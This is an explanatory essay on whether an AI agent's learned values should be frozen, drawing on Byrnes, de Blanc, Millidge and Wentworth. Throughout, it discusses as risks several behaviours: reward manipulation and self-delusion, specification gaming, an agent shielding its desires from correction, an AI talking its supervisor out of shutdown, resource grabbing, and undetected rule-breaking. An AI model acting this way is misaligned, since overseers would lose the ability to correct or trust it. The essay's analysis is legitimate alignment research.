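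Fixed values may not be desirable. Most people's desires change over the decades, and most people think theirs have improved. Byrnes mentions the cynical explanation, that people judge the change by the values they ended up with. His 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a "value drift dilemma". If designers don't lock in any current values, such as the badness of torture, they can't work out what the agent will want once technology and the agent's understanding have changed radically. If they do lock them in, they rule out moral progress and build something brittle.

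This is a reason not to freeze values. It also shows that "fixed" values can mean either fixed scores or a fixed aim. In the earlier smile example, an agent could keep every old score and value posed smiles forever, or it could keep an aim, such as people's happiness, and lower its score for posed smiles once it can recognise them. Designers usually want a fixed aim and improving judgement. The frozen weights can't provide this by themselves, because the old concept didn't distinguish happiness from the shape of a mouth.

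### Values that don't depend on learned concepts

Some values, such as a hungry rat's liking for the taste of food, don't need learned concepts. A designer could also define an artificial agent's goals by its raw inputs, an option de Blanc (2011) considers in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses "ontology" to mean the agent's model of what exists and how those things behave. The range of possible inputs is one part of that model that stays the same when the rest changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI avoids the problem of changing concepts by maximising the input from its reward channel.

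De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about what the agent does to the world. A reward signal is only a stand-in for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cites a similar argument by Ring and Orseau, that agents will deliberately delude themselves by altering their own observations if that maximises their utility. Fixed signals therefore avoid the second premise, but they bring back the specification gaming that freezing was meant to prevent.

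### How much do the important concepts change?

Much learning, such as finding a new route to food, doesn't change the concepts a learner values. Even losing religious faith may change them less than it seems to. Byrnes quotes Wei Dai, who has written about such upheavals in people, as arguing that a world of gods, other people and dumb matter isn't very different from the same world with no gods. The concepts "person" and "suffering" survive that change, but they would be much harder to find in a description of the world only in terms of microscopic particles.

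Some researchers also hope that the world's structure leads different learners to the same "natural abstractions". If "person" is one of these, an agent that learns more should keep the concept or make it more accurate.

Byrnes replies that an agent can change the world it has to describe. To judge a new technology, it has to imagine a future in which people already use that technology, and the natural concepts for that future may differ from today's. Byrnes adds that an agent can also overturn its concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy, before anyone deploys anything new.

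These are arguments rather than measurements, and nobody knows how often a lifelong learner would revise the concepts that matter. It is hard to deny, though, that over a long life some useful learning will change some concept the agent gives great weight, and the argument requires only that. The third premise is too strong if it means that all useful learning changes such concepts.

### Flourishing as a fixed desire

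Byrnes called his 2023 proposal a plan for "mediocre alignment" because he could not say whether it would lead to a good future.

Byrnes tells a story about someone who hears a person they hugely admire say that the moon is wonderful. If this makes a strong enough impression, the listener starts gazing at the moon, collects moon-themed cards and perhaps applies to become an astronaut. In Byrnes's model, the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, so the thought of a moon poster now feels good because the moon is part of it.

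An engineer would produce the same effect in a machine by hand. The agent first learns about the world, including human language, until it has a concept of human flourishing. The engineer looks for the units that represent this concept, for instance by recording which ones become active when a character in a video uses the phrase, and checks that they don't just represent someone saying the words. The engineer then gives the concept a very high valence, sets the valences of other concepts to zero or lets them fade, and limits later updates.

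The plan does guard against one kind of self-deception. A moon lover would not tape a paper disc to the ceiling and alter their mind to believe it was the moon, because they would judge that idea by their present values, under which a paper disc does not count as the moon. For the same reason, an agent that valued flourishing would not deliberately redefine it.

Ordinary learning could still redefine a valued concept by accident. Byrnes admitted in 2023 that engineers would have no control over what happened if the concept's associations stopped fitting together, and could only hope for the best. By 2025 he was more pessimistic. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes concepts as fuzzy bundles of associations that change as an agent learns and thinks. He thinks the major danger of updating desires too little is concept extrapolation, in which an agent applies a valued concept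 to situations unlike those in which it learned the concept.

Suppose the agent's concept of flourishing combines pleasure and freedom, each scored from 0 to 1. In every life it has seen, the two rise and fall together, so their relative weights have never mattered. The agent then thinks of two futures. In one, new drugs give everyone complete pleasure and no freedom (1 and 0). In the other, people have a fair amount of both (0.6 and 0.6).

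If pleasure and freedom count equally toward flourishing, the drugged future scores 0.5 and the other future scores 0.6. If pleasure counts for 70%, the drugged future scores 0.7 and the other still scores 0.6. With the valence of flourishing frozen at 10, the agent rejects the drugs by 6 to 5 in the first case and chooses them by 7 to 6 in the second.

This could happen without the concept changing after the freeze. The concept didn't specify how to weigh pleasure against freedom, because nothing in the agent's experience had required it. So even an agent that stopped revising its concepts could face options they don't cover.

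A person in this position would think about the two futures repeatedly and notice how each one made them feel. Byrnes doesn't know what the machine would do. It might form a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every unfamiliar option and do nothing until other systems outcompeted it. Or it might replace the confused concept with new ones that start with neutral valence, so the machine would be indifferent to people.

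### Why "flourishing" looks safer than it is

People may overestimate how well a concept like flourishing applies to new cases. Byrnes points out that the word is largely a synonym for "good". When someone asks whether a strange future counts as human flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and answer yes if it seems good to them, a judgment that draws on all of their social instincts and moral reasoning. The concept seems to extend well because people apply it to whatever they approve of. Byrnes thinks the same is true of "helpfulness" and "human values".

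The machine would have the concept without those reactions. In a new case, it could only check how closely the case resembled what it had learned to call flourishing. Designers could give it human-like social instincts to consult, but that plan would rely on a good reward function instead of a frozen concept. Byrnes expects a machine without such instincts to make mistakes that would seem blatant to us.

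Millidge doubts that machines are at such a disadvantage. He observes that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions from their training. Byrnes answers this kind of evidence by arguing that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so the situations are less unfamiliar than they look. He also expects brain-like learners to lack the imitation of human text that he thinks makes today's language models behave well. Still, he conceded to Millidge that he might have been thinking about the contrast between people and machines in the wrong way.

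It is also unclear how well people preserve their values when their concepts change. Millidge remarks that an ancient Egyptian would probably think badly of our morality, partly because we don't worship Ra. The Egyptian might come to agree with us after enough reflection, but we would say so whether or not it was true.

Researchers disagree about how much harm bad extrapolation would cause. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a gradual decline or a future that is good but worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting the more extreme failures but concedes he has no crisp argument for this.

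### What gets locked in depends on when

If an agent keeps learning from reward, people can roughly predict what it will come to want by studying its reward function. A frozen agent keeps whatever desires it had when it was frozen, and those depend on its history. Byrnes calls this path dependence.

Suppose two identical agents each spend ten days gardening and ten days teaching, in opposite orders, and earn a reward of 1 every day. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten days raise the value of an activity from 0 to 0.65. If an engineer freezes both critics after ten days, one agent values only gardening and the other values only teaching. If the engineer freezes them after twenty days instead, both agents value both activities equally.

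In a realistic agent, the outcome could also depend on quirks of the training environment or on the agent's random starting weights. Byrnes considers this path dependence a minor danger compared with concept extrapolation, partly because people could still make some guesses about the result. It also matters less when engineers choose the desire and insert it themselves.

Freezing values matters more when the agent does it itself. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so he has never developed the desire to smoke. An artificial agent could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires, or edit its own learning rates. It would often have a motive to do so, just as someone in the middle of a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer. Byrnes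 thinks this motive is strong but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires. An agent that protected its desires would save designers work if those desires were good, but would keep designers from correcting it if they were bad.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc accepts that concepts will change and proposes translating the agent's goal whenever they do. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms. It still has its goal, but it can't tell from the new model which states satisfy it.

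His method builds a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one. Each new state then gets the average value of the old states it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ f(t|s) U_old(t)

Here s is a state in the new model, t is a state in the old one, and f(t|s) is the probability that the map assigns to t given s. The sum runs over all old states.

De Blanc looks for the map that makes the two models as interchangeable as possible. If the agent translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. A search program adjusts this map and a second one in the opposite direction until it can't reduce the total mismatch any further.

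De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matched the new end cells to the old end cells and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells.

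| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal had been the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's translation gives his agent the goal most people would expect, standing at the right end. The last column applies his map to a harder goal. An agent that had wanted the third of four cells would now prefer the fourth of five, which is also one step from the right end. But a designer who had meant "two steps from the left end" would want the third of five. The map resolves this ambiguity by matching predictions, without any information about what the designer meant.

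The smile example has the same difficulty. The agent can see mouths but can't see happiness directly, so a map that matches what it sees would probably translate a posed smile as "smile" and give it the full value of 2. The translation would then preserve the old model's values along with its failure to distinguish posed smiles from happy ones.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also starts from a model that programmers understand well enough to assign values by hand, and he notes that they may not understand a model that an agent has learned from experience. A brain-like learner learns even its first model from experience, so this problem may arise from the start.

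*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes defining the goal by specifications that will match objects in whatever model the agent learns. When its model changes, the agent could in principle search for the objects again instead of translating its old values. But the specifications have to rest on assumptions about what the world contains. To make the agent value people, a designer would need a description that picked out people in every later model, and so would have to solve concept extrapolation in advance.

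### Concepts precise enough to survive

The agent would need no translation if its valued concept were precise enough that new knowledge could never make it ambiguous. Byrnes associates this hope with Jeremy Gillen and other researchers interested in natural abstractions, and he doesn't consider it obviously doomed. But he says the concept must stay precise in every future the agent could bring about and be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly. Pursuing it must also help protect society from other, dangerous AI systems.

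Byrnes knows of no concept that meets all three. For example, "the number of known digits of pi" is very precise, but an agent that wanted only more digits would have a reason to take over every computer it could reach.

Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026) argues that several concepts safety researchers would like to use have a further problem. Empowerment means people's ability to get what they want, and corrigibility is roughly an AI's willingness to help people and let them correct it or shut it down. Both depend on the difference between advising people and manipulating them. An AI that talked its supervisor out of pressing the off switch would be no more corrigible than one that disabled the switch.

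Byrnes argues that people judge whether someone was manipulated by tracing an action back to somebody's free will, which they picture as having no earlier cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the action seems to originate in Bob's will, so Bob has manipulated Ahmed. But every desire has earlier causes, including hormones, upbringing and conversation. The better an agent can predict how these causes shape people's desires, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was really theirs.

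A frozen aversion to manipulation might therefore fade without any change in its weight. Suppose the weight is −20, and a certain sales pitch activates the agent's concept of manipulation at 0.9. The penalty is 18, so the agent rejects a plan that uses the pitch and is otherwise worth 10. Years later, the agent sees the customer as one more system that responds to inputs, and the same pitch activates the concept at only 0.3. The penalty is now 6, so the agent goes ahead with the plan.

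Researchers have tried to define manipulation without relying on free will. Max Harms suggested, as a stopgap, penalising the AI for any difference between what a person values and what they would value if the AI did nothing. Byrnes objected that even a plain fact can change what someone wants, though he later said he might have overstated this. Another idea is to build an AI that informs people but has no preference about what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks such an AI would be bad at explaining anything new, because a good teacher has to care whether the student understands, and what people believe affects what they want.

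The moon seems to follow Byrnes when he walks at night, but he could still work on lunar trajectories at NASA, because he would calculate with a different model and ignore the one in which the moon follows him. This doesn't reassure him about AI. A sophisticated AI might likewise plan with an accurate model of people while its concept of manipulation remained in another model that it no longer used for planning.

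Wentworth replied that a robust concept of non-manipulation probably exists. He argued that a general intelligence solves big problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and that its parts would fail if each could overwrite the others' goals to serve its own. He concluded that any capable mind must have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating one another. Wentworth called this argument frustratingly non-constructive, since it doesn't show what the concept is.

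Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He thinks people keep the larger goal in mind while they work on a smaller one. When Wentworth pointed out that people often lose sight of the larger goal, Byrnes answered that they later notice the failure, feel bad about it and learn to do better. A frozen critic can't learn this way, so if Byrnes is right, an agent with frozen values may have more trouble keeping to its larger goals.

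Byrnes has not ruled out repairing a concept that has confused origins. The concept of temperature began with how hot things feel, and physicists have since worked out a definition that also applies in quantum theory. But nobody has yet done the same for manipulation.

### Pausing updates only in some situations

The brain may already use a partial freeze. Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being offers him a series of secret deals. On the first day, he can save 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him, and he accepts. By the tenth day, the offer is a small bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for the destruction of a planet of happy aliens, and he refuses.

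An AI in a laboratory might respond differently. If it sometimes gains by breaking a rule without getting caught, it learns that undetected rule-breaking is rewarded, and it may move on to worse offences. Byrnes explains the difference by saying that the thought of suffering aliens is itself unpleasant to him. His reward function responds to his thoughts as well as his actions.

This raises the question of how an innate circuit can respond to aliens he has never seen. In his account, the brainstem has built-in detectors for human faces, voices and touch. When these detect a person, they train a predictor that reads the world model and learns which thoughts involve people and their feelings. When no person is present, the training stops, but the predictor keeps working. We can write this as

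F ← F + αp(z − F)

where F is the forecast that somebody is suffering, z is what the innate circuits report, and p is 1 when a person is present and 0 otherwise.

Suppose F is 0.9 when Byrnes thinks of a friend in pain who lives abroad. His innate circuits detect nobody, so z is 0. Without p in the rule and with a learning rate of 0.1, 20 such thoughts would reduce F to 0.11, and he would soon feel nothing for absent friends. With p in the rule, F stays at 0.9 because p is 0, so he still applies the compassion he learns from people who are present to people who are absent.

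The same kind of pause can preserve a mistake. A phobia of spiders can keep confirming itself, as David Burns's fear of heights did on the ladder, because the brain has no innate signal that garden spiders are harmless. The person may then learn nothing from thousands of encounters.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that the compassion example had wrongly led him to associate pausing updates with kindness in general. He now thinks that pausing by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. A person cares about distant aliens because the reward function responds to the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy or suffering. The pause only protects that response from irrelevant evidence.

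A designer who wanted to copy this arrangement would have to decide when to allow updates. The detectors also have to pick out the right beings. If they miss some people, the agent may care about those people no more than most of us care about bacteria. If they respond too readily, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People draw the line in different places, and some move it after reading an argument, such as a blog post that leads them to care about bees.

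Selective pausing does have an advantage over a permanent freeze, because most people meet others nearly every day, and each meeting gives the predictor a chance to adjust to whatever the world model has learned since the last one. Concepts can therefore drift only between corrections. The method would be less reliable for an agent that rarely dealt with people or could control how they reacted to it. Byrnes argues both sides of this in the same work. His pessimistic argument is that people start to behave badly or irrationally without social contact or when they hold unchecked power. In his optimistic reply, he says that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble.

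### What each option gives up

| Option | What stays fixed | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the readout | The weight on each concept | Control over what the concepts come to mean |
| Freeze the readout and the concepts beneath it | The score of any given input | Better judgement from new knowledge |
| Keep correcting values against the reward function | The reward function | Protection from specification gaming |
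| Pause updates in some situations | What the agent learned before each pause | Correction of any mistakes that the pause protects |

Millidge calls the second option "pure conservatism". He mentions it, without recommending it, as the only general answer he can think of for arbitrarily strange situations. It amounts to giving the critic its own frozen copy of the old features. This would stop the drift, but it would preserve any morality equally well, including an ancient Egyptian's.

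Pure conservatism also means that nothing corrects the critic when it overrates a plan, and a planner that kept learning would get better at finding such plans over the years. It would then be exploiting errors in the frozen critic, much as an agent exploits a flawed reward function in specification gaming.

Byrnes now leans towards continuing to correct an agent's values against the reward function because people already live that way, though neither this nor freezing them seems acceptable to him. If the agent keeps learning from signals about what is good, new technology will eventually create situations where those signals no longer mean what the designers intended. If it stops, its earlier lessons will lose their meaning as its concepts change.

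To limit the danger, he would first use the agent as an adviser on how to protect the world from dangerous AI, which would postpone some of the technological changes. The agent's concepts could still change through thinking alone. He also expects the agent to use foresight to protect the values it cares about, as he does when he avoids cigarettes. That would help only if its values were already good when it began to protect them.
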